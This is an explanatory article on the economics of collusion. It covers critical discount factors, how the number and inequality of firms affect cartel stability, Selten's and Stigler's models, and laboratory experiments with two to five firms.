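# How the number and inequality of firms affect whether collusion holds

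## The condition an agreement among rivals must meet

Rival firms collude when they hold back from competing, for example by keeping prices high or output low, because each expects the others to do the same. Competition among sellers of the same product pushes the price down towards cost, but if they all charge what a monopolist would, they can share a monopolist's profit. However, when everyone else keeps the price high, any one firm can cut its own price slightly, take its rivals' customers and earn far more than its share. Economists call this deviation, or cheating.

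Cartel agreements are illegal in most countries, so a firm whose partner cheats cannot sue. Asker and Nocke explain in their survey of the field, *Collusion, mergers, and related antitrust issues*, that such an agreement must therefore enforce itself. It lasts only while every member expects to profit more from keeping it than from breaking it. Whether firms can meet that condition depends on facts that an outsider can often find out, such as how many firms there are and how much each could produce.

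Firms can collude explicitly, by communicating directly (a cartel), or tacitly, by watching and responding to one another. Asker and Nocke give an example of tacit collusion from Perth, Australia, where petrol stations had to post their prices on a government website a day ahead. From 2009 one chain, BP, began raising most of its prices on Wednesdays. By mid-2010 the next-largest chain, Caltex, was following on Thursdays, and the market eventually settled into a regular Thursday increase, with higher margins than before.

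The boundary between explicit and tacit collusion is less clear than the definitions suggest. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, distinguish starting an agreement from running it. Firms might meet once to settle terms and never speak again. Economists would call that explicit collusion, but lawyers would probably call it a "tacit agreement", and American courts have some discretion over whether conspiracy law covers it. The incentive to cheat is the same whatever the label, and whether the firms agree to limit price competition or something else. A restraint agreement is any agreement among rivals to do less of something each would gain from doing alone, such as a pact among AI companies to slow their development work.

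### The repeated game

If firms compete for only one period, each does the best it can for itself, given what the others do. The resulting price or output is called the Nash level. Promising to hold back would not change this outcome, because there is no later period in which the others could punish a firm that broke its promise.

Repetition changes this, because tomorrow's profit can depend on today's conduct. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, analysed games that players repeat without end ("supergames"). As Fudenberg and Maskin summarise the result, players who care enough about the future can sustain any outcome that is better for all of them than a one-period Nash equilibrium. One can calculate how much they must care.

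Take the simplest arrangement. Every firm keeps to the agreement as long as everyone has kept to it so far. After any deviation, all go back to the Nash level for good. Three numbers describe a firm's position in each period:

- C, its profit while the agreement holds
- D, its profit in the period when it cheats and the others do not
- P, its profit in each period of punishment

The discount factor, written δ, is the weight from 0 to 1 that the firm gives next period's profit relative to this period's. A profit of C in every period from now on is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C / (1 − δ). A firm that cheats collects D once and then P for ever, starting next period, which is worth D + δP / (1 − δ). The firm keeps to the agreement if

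C / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δP / (1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δP, and solving for δ gives the condition in its usual form:

δ ≥ δ* = (D − C) / (D − P).

This δ* is the critical discount factor, the lowest at which the firm does not gain by cheating. The numerator is the one-period gain from cheating. The denominator is that gain plus C − P, the amount the cheater loses in each period of punishment. A larger gain from cheating raises δ*, which makes collusion harder to sustain, and a harsher punishment lowers it. When firms differ, each has its own C, D and P and therefore its own threshold, and the firm with the highest threshold determines whether the agreement holds.

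### Two equal firms

Suppose two identical firms split a profit of 100 per period, so that C is 50. D and P depend on how the firms compete, and economists use two standard models of this.

In Bertrand competition, firms set prices and buyers choose the cheapest. Two firms with the same cost undercut each other until the price equals that cost and they make no profit, so P is 0. A firm that cheats can win every customer by charging slightly less than its rival, so D is almost 100. The threshold is therefore (100 − 50) / (100 − 0) = 0.5. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) use this case as their benchmark in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. A firm with a δ of 0.6 values the agreement at 50 / 0.4 = 125, more than the 100 it could earn by cheating today. At a δ of 0.4, the agreement is worth only about 83, so the firm cheats.

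In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities and total output sets the price. The model suits industries where output takes time to change. Suppose the price is 20 minus total output and production costs nothing. A monopolist would sell 10 units at a price of 10, for a profit of 100, so two colluding firms sell 5 units each and earn 50 each. If one cheats while the other stays at 5, its best output is 7.5 units, which lowers the price to 7.5 and earns it 56.25. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm sells 6⅔ units and earns about 44.4. So δ* is 6.25 / 11.8, or roughly 0.53. This is close to the Bertrand figure because cheating on quantity adds much less profit than cheating on price, but returning to competition also reduces profit much less.

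Both thresholds assume that firms punish cheating by simply returning to competition, but harsher punishments are possible. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a teaching chapter, works through "carrot and stick" strategies, in which the firms overproduce for one period after a deviation and then return to colluding. In the Cournot example, each firm would produce 20 units and the price would fall to zero. The cheater gains 6.25 in the current period and loses 50 in the next, so a δ of 0.125 is enough to deter cheating. Harsher punishment can't lower the threshold in the Bertrand case, because a firm can always earn zero by staying out of the market and the ordinary punishment already reduces its profit to zero. A δ* is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which punishment the calculation assumes.

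### What the discount factor stands for

δ looks like a measure of temperament, and in part it is. A firm short of cash, or one whose managers expect to leave soon, gives the future less weight. For a firm that can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate R per period, Ivaldi and colleagues put δ at 1 / (1 + R). On that reading a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an interest rate of 100% per period, which would seem to let almost any pair of firms collude. The catch lies in the word "period". It means the time a cheater has before its rivals respond, and that can be a good deal longer than a billing cycle.

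Ivaldi and colleagues show that if the two price-setting firms compete only once every T periods, the condition becomes δ^T ≥ 0.5. Firms with a monthly discount factor of 0.99, equivalent to an interest rate of about 13% a year, meet it easily if they set prices every month. If they bid for contracts that come up every five years, δ^T is 0.99^60, or about 0.55, and they only just meet it. At six years it is 0.48 and they fail. The United States government has made use of this by buying vaccines in bulk, which makes each contract larger and the next one further off.

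Slow detection has the same effect as rare meetings, because a cheater whom nobody notices for T periods keeps its gain for T periods. Uncertain detection, by contrast, causes occasional price wars when no one has cheated. The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1964 that secret price cuts are a cartel's central problem, and later models considered firms that see only their own sales. When those sales collapse, a firm cannot tell whether a rival has cheated or demand has dried up. The firms have to punish anyway, since otherwise every cheater would blame the market. If demand vanishes in one period out of five, the threshold for two price-setting firms rises from 0.5 to 0.625, even when the punishment is a permanent price war. If it vanishes more than half the time, the firms cannot sustain collusion, however patient they are.

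Collusion is also harder to sustain when the market may not last. If the market has a 10% chance of disappearing each period, the firms should multiply their discount factor by 0.9. Gradual decline has a similar effect. For a market that shrinks by a fifth each period, the formula in Ivaldi and colleagues again gives a threshold of 0.625. Growth of a quarter per period lowers the threshold to 0.4, provided it does not attract new firms, which in practice it often does. Ivaldi and colleagues also argue that innovation makes collusion harder. A firm that expects a breakthrough to put it or a rival far ahead expects less future profit from the agreement, and if it is the one that gets ahead, its rivals will be less able to hurt it.

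### What δ* leaves open

The threshold δ* is useful for comparing market structures. If a merger or a new entrant lowers δ*, collusion becomes easier to sustain, other things equal, and if it raises δ*, collusion becomes harder. But the threshold does not predict whether firms will collude. When their actual δ is above it, perpetual collusion and perpetual competition are both possible outcomes, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economic theory gives little guidance on which one a particular industry will reach. Asker and Nocke more bluntly call the theory's predictive power "poor". They add that when δ is far from the threshold, a small change in the number of firms has no effect in the basic model, because δ stays on the same side of the threshold.

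Laboratory experiments suggest that failing this condition is fairly strong evidence against collusion, but that meeting it is rather weak evidence in favour. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette had people repeatedly play a game in which two players do best jointly by cooperating but each gains by defecting. Cooperation fell to low levels as the players gained experience in games where the theory ruled it out. Their later survey of such experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), found cooperation more likely where the theory allows it, but by no means assured.

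Meeting the condition is weak evidence that collusion will hold, partly because the formula assumes a working agreement, in which the firms know what they have agreed, can see a breach, will act on it, and face no outside competitors. In practice, the firms have to achieve each of these things.

The firms need terms that all of them accept. With many products this is hard even for two firms that are on speaking terms, which is why simple rules are popular. When Robert Crandall, the head of American Airlines, telephoned his counterpart at Braniff in 1982 to propose an end to their fare war, he did not go through the routes one by one. He suggested that both airlines raise fares by 20%. (The other man was recording the call and gave the tape to the Department of Justice.)

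Colluding firms need to detect cheating, and real cartels work hard to do so. The Sugar Institute, which 14 American refiners set up in 1927, forbade discounts on water-damaged sugar unless the seller circulated full details, because a refiner could otherwise record undamaged sugar as damaged to give a favoured customer a secret price cut. But more information is not always better for a cartel. Asker and Nocke cite work by Sugaya and Wolitzky showing that it can also help a firm choose the best moment to cheat.

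Ivaldi and colleagues set two conditions for effective punishment: the loss must be large enough to deter deviation, and carrying out the punishment must be in the punishers' own interest once a firm has deviated. The second is harder to judge from outside, because price wars cost everyone money. Firms will flood a market with expensively made goods only if refusing would cost them more later. Some punishments are cheaper because they have a single target. In one European case, shipping companies were accused of chartering "fighting ships" to sail in direct competition with one rival's vessels.

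Finally, outsiders must not be able to break the agreement by expanding output, entering the market or, if they are large buyers, taking their business elsewhere.

Competition authorities use much the same list. The European Commission's draft merger guidelines discuss coordination under the headings of reaching terms, monitoring and deterrence, and disruption. This description is based on the text that ERT (2026), an association of large European companies, annexed to its consultation response.

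### The tests in order

Someone judging whether a particular set of firms can sustain collusion can start with the number of firms, which sets the benchmark for firms that are alike. Differences in capacities, costs and products then show which firm is furthest from that benchmark and so most likely to cheat. Outsiders and entry come last because they determine whether restraint by the members would achieve anything, even if all of them kept to the agreement.

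1. Number of firms. The assessor needs to know how many independent firms would have to take part, how they would share the gains, and whether they can talk to one another.
2. Capacities. This calls for each firm's spare capacity, meaning how much more it could supply at short notice. Spare capacity determines both what a firm could gain by cheating and how hard it could hit back at another firm that did.
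3. Costs and products. The assessor compares unit costs and product quality across the firms and asks what price or output each would choose if it could dictate the terms.
4. Outsiders. Here the task is to identify the firms that would stay out of the agreement or have unusual reasons to break it, and to estimate how far and how fast they could expand.
5. Entry. The assessor finds out what a newcomer would need in money, time, technology and permissions, and whether the profits from collusion would be large enough, and last long enough, to make the attempt worthwhile.

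## How the number of firms changes the temptation to cheat

An assessor can count every seller in the market, only the sellers that can affect the outcome, or only those that the others would invite into an agreement. These counts can differ greatly, and choosing the wrong one can make a market look much more or much less prone to collusion than it is.

### Which firms to count

If the assessor defines the market too narrowly, the count leaves out real rivals. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) compared newspaper advertising rates in 53 cities in 1939, adjusting for circulation. Rates were about 5% below average in cities with two evening papers and about 5% above average in cities with one. Of the 23 cities with one evening paper, 10 also had an independent morning paper. Rates were about 4% below average in those 10 cities and about 12% above average in the other 13, though the samples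 are small. An assessor who counted only evening papers would have called all 23 cities monopolies.

Drawing the market too widely causes the opposite mistake. A country might have twelve cement makers, but if cement is expensive to transport, a builder may have only two within reach, and two firms can collude far more easily than twelve.

It is harder to decide whether to count small sellers, because that depends on how much they can expand. Suppose eight firms sell a product and three of them own 90% of the capacity. If the other five are already producing all they can, they cannot take customers from the big three, so the assessor should count three firms. If the five could expand several times over within months, an agreement among the three would fail even if they all kept to it, and the assessor would have to ask whether all eight could agree.

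In the formulas below, n is the number of firms in the agreement. The formulas apply only if firms outside the agreement cannot expand enough to spoil it.

### The threshold for n equal firms

Take the price-setting (Bertrand) case first. If n identical firms share a collusive profit of 100, C is 100/n. As with two firms, D is almost 100 and P is 0, so the critical discount factor is

δ* = (100 − 100/n) / 100 = 1 − 1/n.

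The size of the market cancels out of the threshold, but the number of firms matters because it determines each firm's share of the collusive profit. A firm with a smaller share has more to gain by cheating and less to lose afterwards. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a firm with a share s has a threshold of 1 − s, so a firm with only 10% needs a δ of at least 0.9, even if it has just one partner. They warn against reading too much into unequal shares, though, because these usually reflect differences in cost or product that themselves affect collusion.

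For the quantity-setting (Cournot) case, suppose again that the price is 20 minus total output and production costs nothing. The colluding firms together sell 10 units at a price of 10, so C is again 100/n. If one firm cheats, the others still supply 10(n − 1)/n units. The cheater's best output is then 5(n + 1)/n units, which gives it a profit of D = 25(n + 1)²/n². In the Nash equilibrium each firm earns P = 400/(n + 1)². Putting these into the formula for δ* and simplifying gives

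δ* = (n + 1)² / (n² + 6n + 1).

The table gives both thresholds, with the highest interest rate per period at which firms could still sustain the monopoly outcome.

| Number of firms | Bertrand δ* | Highest interest rate | Cournot δ* | Highest interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.53 | 89% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% | 0.57 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 33% | 0.61 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 25% | 0.64 | 56% |
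| 6 | 0.83 | 20% | 0.67 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11% | 0.75 | 33% |

The Cournot threshold rises slowly because a firm that cheats on quantity lowers the price of everything it sells. With five firms, each sells 2 units at a price of 10 and earns 20. A cheater does best by selling 6 units, but this pushes the price down to 6, so its profit rises only to 36. A cheater among five price-setting firms would raise its profit from 20 to almost 100.

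In the Cournot model, punishment also costs a cheater more per period with five firms (20 − 11.1 = 8.9) than with two (50 − 44.4 = 5.6). The loss is greatest with four firms and then shrinks, slowly at first. In the Bertrand model, each additional firm reduces the loss, because competition leaves every firm with no profit and a member of a larger group earned less from colluding.

Neither formula has a sharp break at any number of firms. In the Bertrand model, the discount factor needed for collusion rises most between two firms and three, and less with each firm after that. The maximum number of firms that can collude in a particular market depends on their actual discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.6, two price-setting firms can sustain the monopoly price but three cannot. If firms set prices monthly and have a monthly δ of 0.99, up to 100 of them can collude under the formula. If the same firms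 bid for contracts every five years, only two can.

The table also makes Cournot collusion look more fragile than it is, because the thresholds are for the full monopoly outcome. Four firms with a δ of 0.5 can't sustain that outcome, which requires 0.61, but they can sustain an agreement to produce about 2.83 units each instead of 2.5. Each then earns 24.6, compared with 25 under full collusion and 16 under competition. Bertrand firms selling identical products can't make collusion easier to sustain by agreeing on a lower price, because that reduces the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment in the same proportion and leaves the threshold unchanged.

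### Terms, detection and punishment

Both formulas assume that the firms have already agreed on terms and that they notice any cheating at once. Agreeing and noticing cheating are both harder with more firms, so few people would expect 100 firms to collude just because they set prices every month.

Ivaldi and colleagues argue that to settle on terms, firms relying on a tacit understanding need an obvious price and an obvious way to divide the market. These become less obvious as the number of firms rises, particularly if the firms differ. They call this intuitive but concede that there is little economic literature on it. Stigler points out that an agreement rarely concerns a single price. Buyers differ in how much they order, how urgently they need it and how much they cost to serve, and the most profitable agreement would account for these differences.

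The same applies to agreements about things other than price. Stigler thought collusion was less feasible when its basis was less clear. He contrasted lobbying for favourable legislation, where rivals can easily see what would suit them all, with choosing directions of research, where they cannot. On that view, adding firms should matter most where they have a lot to agree on.

Stigler took it as a fact that firms cannot collude when there are many of them, and looked for the reason in the difficulty of detecting secret price cuts. A firm has to infer its rivals' price cuts from lost customers, but it also loses customers by chance.

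Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, illustrate this with 60 buyers who each buy one unit a week. If six sellers charge the same price and the buyers choose among them at random, each seller averages 10 sales a week. But each seller will make fewer than eight sales in about one week in five, even if nobody is cheating. With four sellers, the average is 15 and chance variation is smaller relative to that average.

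Suppose one of the six sellers in this market secretly cuts its price and raises its sales by half, from 10 a week to 15. Each rival loses only one sale a week. A rival that sees only its own sales would need about 33 weeks of records to distinguish that loss from chance, using two standard deviations as the test. With four sellers, the same 50% increase takes 2.5 sales a week from each rival, which would notice after about seven weeks. With two sellers, the rival loses 15 sales a week and would notice in the first week.

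Stigler calculated how much business a price-cutter could take before its rivals became suspicious. In one of his cases there are 100 buyers, each with a 90% chance of returning to its usual seller. The amount a cheater can safely take from any one rival hardly depends on the number of sellers. It is 5.8% of the cheater's average sales with four sellers and 5.4% with ten. But the cheater can take this amount from every rival, so the total is about 17% with four sellers and almost 50% with ten. If the other nine sellers pooled their information, they could reduce the total to less than 30%.

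Stigler's own evidence suggested that the number of rivals has a modest effect on prices. He studied advertising rates in 1961 at 345 radio stations in four Midwestern states, in counties with between 1 and 13 stations. Rates were only about 5% lower in counties with twice as many stations, and that difference could have been due to chance. He thought this fitted his theory, in which the number of buyers, the proportion of new buyers and the relative sizes of the firms matter as much as the number of sellers. Across 17 industries, he found no relation between profitability and concentration among those whose four largest firms produced less than about 80% of output.

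Punishing a cheater is also harder in a larger group, because a price war hurts every member. Among equal firms, those that kept the agreement bear half of the lost profit if one of two firms cheats, and nine-tenths if one of ten does. They may prefer to overlook a small breach or negotiate a new agreement, and a firm that expects this has less reason to keep the current one.

A larger group may also suffer more from the price wars that break out when nobody has cheated. Garrod and Olczak (2016), in *Collusion, Firm Numbers and Asymmetries Revisited*, find that these wars can become longer and more frequent as the number of equal firms rises, which makes tacit collusion less profitable.

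### Why four firms join and six do not

The best-known claim that collusion breaks down at a particular number of firms comes from Selten (1973), *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many*. The paper examines whether firms would join an agreement to limit their output, not whether they would cheat on it, because it assumes that such agreements are binding.

The model has three stages. Each firm first decides whether to take part in the negotiations, without knowing what the others have decided. The firms that take part can then agree on a quota for each member, and finally every firm chooses its output. The model uses simple Cournot demand and costs, so we can use the earlier example instead of Selten's units.

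If all n firms join the cartel, they share the monopoly profit and each gets 100/n. Now suppose one firm stays out. The cartel's best total output is still 10 units, but the outsider adds 5 more, so the price falls to 5 and the outsider earns 25. With four firms, a member's share is also 25, so nobody gains by staying out. With five firms, the share is only 20, and every firm would rather be the outsider.

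Selten looked for a solution that treats identical firms alike. With two, three or four firms, all of them join the cartel for certain. With five or more, each firm joins with some probability. With five firms, at least four must join for the cartel to be worthwhile. Each joins with a probability of 53%, so a worthwhile cartel forms 22% of the time. With six firms, at least four must still join, but each joins with a probability of only 19%, so a worthwhile cartel forms only about 1% of the time.

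This sharp drop depends on Selten's assumptions. He expected a dividing line under other cost and demand conditions too, but not necessarily at five firms. The drop also depends on his requirement that firms be treated alike. If four of the five firms formed a cartel and one stayed out, the members would earn 12.5 each and the outsider 25. Even the members would do slightly better than the 12.2 a firm can expect when everyone decides at random. Selten ruled this outcome out because no firm has more reason than another to accept the less profitable role, though one may have such a reason when firms differ.

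The firms in the model also cannot make joining conditional. If each of the five could commit to join only if all the others did, a firm that refused would bring back competition and earn 11.1, compared with 20 if it joined. An assessor applying Selten's argument therefore needs to know whether the agreement would go ahead without a firm that declined.

### When more firms make collusion easier

Kühn (2012), in *How Market Fragmentation Can Facilitate Collusion*, finds that dividing capacity among many firms can help them collude, and can raise the highest price they can sustain, if each firm's capacity is small relative to total demand. This challenges economists' frequent advice that governments divide capacity in this way before opening a regulated market to competition. The 1 − 1/n formula assumes that a cheater can serve the whole market, but a firm with limited capacity can't. If demand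 is 100 units and each of five firms can produce only 30, a firm that cheats raises its sales from 20 to 30, rather than to 100.

Kühn suggests that this could explain why the break-up of electricity generation in England did not reduce the gap between prices and costs. The result is about dividing a fixed amount of capacity among more firms, so it does not apply when a new firm adds capacity. It also assumes that firms can see what their rivals do. In Garrod and Olczak's model, where they cannot, dividing the same capacity among more equal firms makes explicit collusion easier but has an ambiguous effect on tacit collusion.

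Another objection, from Coleff and Rubbini (2025), is that firms have more to gain from colluding as their number rises, because profits under competition fall faster than profits under collusion. Werden and Baumann (1986) had already made a version of this argument for the Cournot model in *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition in Which Four Are Few but Three Are Not*.

In the Cournot example, colluding raises each firm's profit by 5.6 with two firms, 8.3 with three and 9.0 with four. The gain then declines slowly, to 8.9 with five firms and 6.3 with eleven. But it keeps growing as a percentage of competitive profit, from 12.5% with two firms to 80% with five and 227% with eleven.

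If colluding has a fixed cost for each firm, such as the legal risk of attending a meeting, the relevant measure is the absolute gain, which in this example is greatest for four firms. If the cost rises and falls with profits, the percentage gain is more informative.

The argument requires that competition between two or three firms still leaves them with a reasonable profit, as it does in the Cournot model or when products differ. In the basic Bertrand model, competition between two firms already reduces profits to zero, so a third firm cannot lower them further. The gain from colluding is then each firm's share of the monopoly profit, which falls from 50 to 33 when the third firm enters.

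A larger reward also doesn't make it easier for firms to agree on terms or catch cheats. But it may help explain why the effect of the number of firms is hard to isolate. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that changing the number of firms while holding the incentives to collude constant did not change the overall rate of collusion.

Coleff and Rubbini offer their argument as one explanation for cartels with many members, which are common among those authorities have caught. Garrod and Olczak report that in various samples of cartels prosecuted in the United States in the twentieth century, the median number of members was between six and ten. For European Commission cases from 1990 to 2006, it was five. Small cartels may be harder to detect, but samples of legal cartels, which had no need to hide, don't fit the expected pattern either.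 Garrod and Olczak favour a different explanation, that a few similar firms can often keep prices high without forming a cartel.

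## What laboratory markets show about two, three and four firms

Samples of real cartels are a poor guide to how many firms can collude, because nobody knows how many other groups tried and failed, or succeeded and escaped detection. In a laboratory, economists pay volunteers, mostly students, to run imaginary firms. They choose the number of firms, can calculate in advance what competition should produce, and record every decision.

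Fouraker and Siegel ran one of the first such experiments in 1963, and Engel (2015) uses it in *Tacit Collusion* to explain the method. They put 291 students in separate cubicles and assigned them at random to markets with two or three sellers. The students never learned who their rivals were and could communicate only through their prices or quantities. Each had a table showing the profit from every combination of choices. An assistant played the buyers, following a fixed demand curve, and at the end the students exchanged their profits for cash. Later experimenters replaced the assistant with a computer but kept most of the rest of the design.

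Most of these experiments last a fixed number of rounds. If the players know that number, care only about money and expect each other to reason the same way, they should never collude. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so everyone competes then. That removes the threat that would deter cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first round. People collude anyway. The results therefore show how people behave when they meet repeatedly, rather than whether δ exceeds δ*.

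### How economists score collusion

A price of 8 may be collusive in one market and competitive in another, so economists compare the outcome with two benchmarks. The upper benchmark is the joint-profit maximum, which a monopolist would choose, and the lower one is often the Nash level. The collusion score is the distance from the Nash level to the actual outcome, divided by the distance from the Nash level to the joint-profit maximum.

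In the earlier Cournot example, where the price is 20 minus total output, the Nash price for two firms is 6.67 and the price that maximizes their joint profit is 10. If the price settles at 8, the score is (8 − 6.67) / (10 − 6.67), or 0.4. A score of 0 means no collusion and 1 means full collusion. A negative score means the firms competed harder than they would in the Nash equilibrium.

Some economists instead measure collusion from the competitive level, where price equals cost. In the example, that is a price of zero, so a price of 8 scores 0.8. The choice of starting point can change whether a market counts as collusive. In one of Fouraker and Siegel's three-seller markets, the competitive output was 60 units, the Nash output 45 and the joint-profit maximum 30. Average output in the second-last round was 48.1. Engel scores this as 40% collusion, measured from the competitive level, but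 the score is minus 21% when measured from the Nash level.

Engel prefers the competitive scale because high prices harm buyers whether or not collusion causes them. The Nash scale is more useful for judging whether an agreement holds, because it excludes the markup over cost that a market with few sellers has even without collusion.

### "Two are few and four are many"

In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), the best-known test of group size, Huck, Normann and Oechssler ran 26 markets in which two to five identical firms chose quantities of the same product. The title echoes Selten's, but these firms could neither talk nor sign binding agreements. Each group stayed together for 25 rounds, and the price fell by a fixed amount for each extra unit produced.

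In *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*, Horstmann (2016) rescored the results on both scales. The output ratios in the table follow from his scores.

| Number of firms | Groups | Output relative to Nash level | Score from Nash level | Score from competitive level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
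| 5 | 6 | 1.04 | −0.11 | 0.26 |

Firms noticeably held back from competing only in markets with two firms. The gaps between two firms and three, and between two and four, are unlikely to be due to chance, but the small gap between three and four could easily be.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler also reviewed earlier quantity-setting experiments and concluded that four firms are usually enough to prevent tacit collusion. Even two firms did not always collude. Fouraker and Siegel's fully informed pairs produced about 6% more than the Nash level, according to Horstmann's scores. In an experiment by Bosch-Domènech and Vriend, pairs produced about 7% less than the Nash level in an easy version, but about 4% more when they had less information about the market.

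The slogan thus means that when firms cannot talk, two sometimes hold back output and four usually don't. It doesn't settle the case of three. Even four firms that don't collude can charge more than cost. In the Cournot example, four firms producing at the Nash level sell at a price of 4 something that costs nothing to make.

### Whether three firms behave like two or like four

Horstmann pooled ten experiments that varied the number of firms. Collusion was 26 to 35 percentage points higher in markets with two firms than in markets with three, depending on the scale used to measure it. He found no reliable difference between markets with three firms and markets with four, but only three of the ten experiments had tested both. This unresolved comparison matters most to merger authorities, because they often have to decide whether a market can go from four firms to three.

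He then ran a larger experiment of his own, with 212 students, 60 rounds and slightly different products. The students could see each rival's price, quantity and profit. Measured from the Nash level, price-setting markets scored 0.83 with two firms, 0.61 with three and 0.43 with four. Quantity-setting markets scored 0.63, 0.40 and 0.28. The average fell with each added firm, but the drop from three to four could still have been due to chance. So could the drop in a further experiment with 84 students, in which one firm had a better product than its rivals. Price-setting markets in that experiment scored 0.33 with three firms and 0.24 with four.

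Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) later reached a firmer conclusion in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, which combines a meta-analysis with two experiments on 368 participants, compared with 296 in Horstmann's earlier version. They report that collusion falls strictly from two firms to three and from three to four, whether the firms are equal or unequal and whether they set prices or quantities. Small experiments can detect the effect of a third firm, but the effect of a fourth is smaller and took more participants to establish.

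Four firms can also sometimes restrain competition considerably. Horstmann's four-firm markets went between a quarter and a half of the way from the Nash level to the joint-profit maximum, while those in Huck, Normann and Oechssler's experiment went less than a tenth of the way. Horstmann's players had more rounds, and their products differed, which softens the effect of a rival's price cut. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered.

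Engel's meta-study is much larger, covering 657 experimental treatments from 140 papers. Measured from the competitive level, collusion averaged 56% with two firms. Compared with two firms, it was 12 points lower with three, 26 points lower with four, and only 12 points lower with five. The averages for larger groups are erratic because few experiments have tested them. When Engel allowed for similarities between results from the same paper, the difference between two and three firms was no longer statistically reliable.

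Part of that decline may not involve collusion. On the competitive scale, Cournot firms selling identical products score 67% with two firms, 50% with three and 40% with four when they play at the Nash level. Engel's sample mixes such markets with price-setting ones, where the Nash level often equals cost, so his averages don't show how much of the decline comes from weaker collusion and how much from stronger ordinary competition.

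### What changes over 1,200 rounds

Twenty-five rounds may be too few for firms to find a way to collude. In 2015 Daniel Friedman, Steffen Huck and two colleagues reported that markets of two and three firms started out very competitive but became increasingly collusive over 1,200 rounds. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) repeated the test with two and four firms.

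Players stayed in the same groups throughout, and each round lasted four seconds. They knew that the price fell as total output rose, but not how output translated into profit. After every round, they saw what each firm had produced and earned.

In the first 50 rounds, even the two-firm markets produced 13% more than the Nash level. In the last 400, they produced 11% less on average, because three of the six sustained the joint-profit maximum while the other three settled near the Nash level.

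None of the six four-firm markets sustained collusion. One came close to the joint-profit maximum around round 800 but then returned to the Nash level. Output in these markets fell for about 600 rounds and then stopped falling, and over the last 400 it was still 12% above the Nash level. With only six markets of each size, Oechssler and colleagues cannot rule out that a few groups of four would sustain collusion. Their result does suggest that four firms that cannot talk won't sustain collusion just because they have more time.

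### Why the number matters

A third firm changes the incentives to collude, usually lowers the Nash level, and adds another person whose intentions the others have to guess. Experimenters have tried to separate these effects.

Orzen (2007), in *Counterintuitive number effects in experimental oligopolies*, used a market in which ordinary competition should produce higher prices when there are more firms. Some customers in this market buy without comparing prices. As the number of firms rises, each firm is less likely to be the cheapest, so charging those customers a high price becomes more attractive than competing for the rest.

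When Orzen gave players new rivals each round, prices were higher with four firms than with two, as predicted. When the same players stayed together, pairs charged much more than when rivals changed, while groups of four charged about the same in both cases. The predicted difference disappeared, and by the end pairs charged more than groups of four. Because the market was otherwise the same, this suggests that repeated contact raised the pairs' prices.

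That leaves open whether four firms fail because cheating pays better or because trusting three others is harder. Horstmann's meta-analysis gives some reason to doubt the first explanation. It compares collusion with an index of the incentive to collude, (C − P) / (D − C), which equals the highest interest rate in the earlier table of thresholds. Across the experiments, the index had almost no correlation with collusion measured from the Nash level. Its correlation with collusion measured from the competitive level was about 0.59, but that measure also reflects differences in the Nash level.

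Hanaki and Masiliūnas tested the incentive explanation directly in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*. In an ordinary Cournot market, a firm's price depends on its rivals' total output, but in their modified version it depended on the rivals' average output. This gave a firm facing one rival the same possible profits and the same gain from cheating as a firm facing three.

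In the ordinary markets, groups of four firms produced 30% more than the Nash level and pairs produced 2% more. In the modified markets, output was 2% below the Nash level with two firms, 1% below with three and equal to it with four. Hanaki and Masiliūnas concluded that incentives, or the position of the benchmarks among the available choices, explain the usual effect of the number of firms.

This test is limited because even the pairs hardly colluded, so there was little collusion for an extra firm to reduce. Individual choices did vary with group size. In the modified markets, a firm chose an output closer to the joint-profit maximum than to the Nash level in an average of 5.8 of 20 rounds with two firms, 4.1 with three and 3.0 with four. But choices in the smaller markets were more spread out in both directions, so some of those "collusive" rounds may have been experiments or mistakes.

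In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2025) used a game that makes collusion easier. Players could cooperate or defect, could switch at any moment, and did not know when the game would end. In the basic version, each player earned 14 if everyone cooperated and 10 if everyone defected. A lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. These payoffs were the same in groups of two, three, four, six and nine, because they depended on the proportion of the other players who cooperated. The critical discount factor was therefore 0.5 for every group size.

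Trusting the others was still riskier with more firms. Suppose each partner has an even chance of keeping to the agreement at the start, and any breach ends it for good. The probability that the agreement survives the start is then 1/2 with one partner, 1/8 with three and 1/256 with eight.

Let g be the extra profit from cheating alone and l the loss from being the only one to cooperate, both as multiples of the gain from full cooperation. Cooperating at the start costs a player (g + l)/2 on average, compared with defecting. In return, the player gains 1 in every later period, but only if all n − 1 others also cooperate, which happens with a probability of (1/2)^(n−1). Cooperation is therefore worth the risk if

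δ ≥ (g + l) / (g + l + (1/2)^(n−2)).

In the basic version, g and l are both 1, so the threshold is 0.67 with two players, 0.80 with three, 0.89 with four, 0.97 with six and 0.996 with nine. The ordinary threshold is 0.5 for all of these groups, so an assessor who used it alone would see no difference between them.

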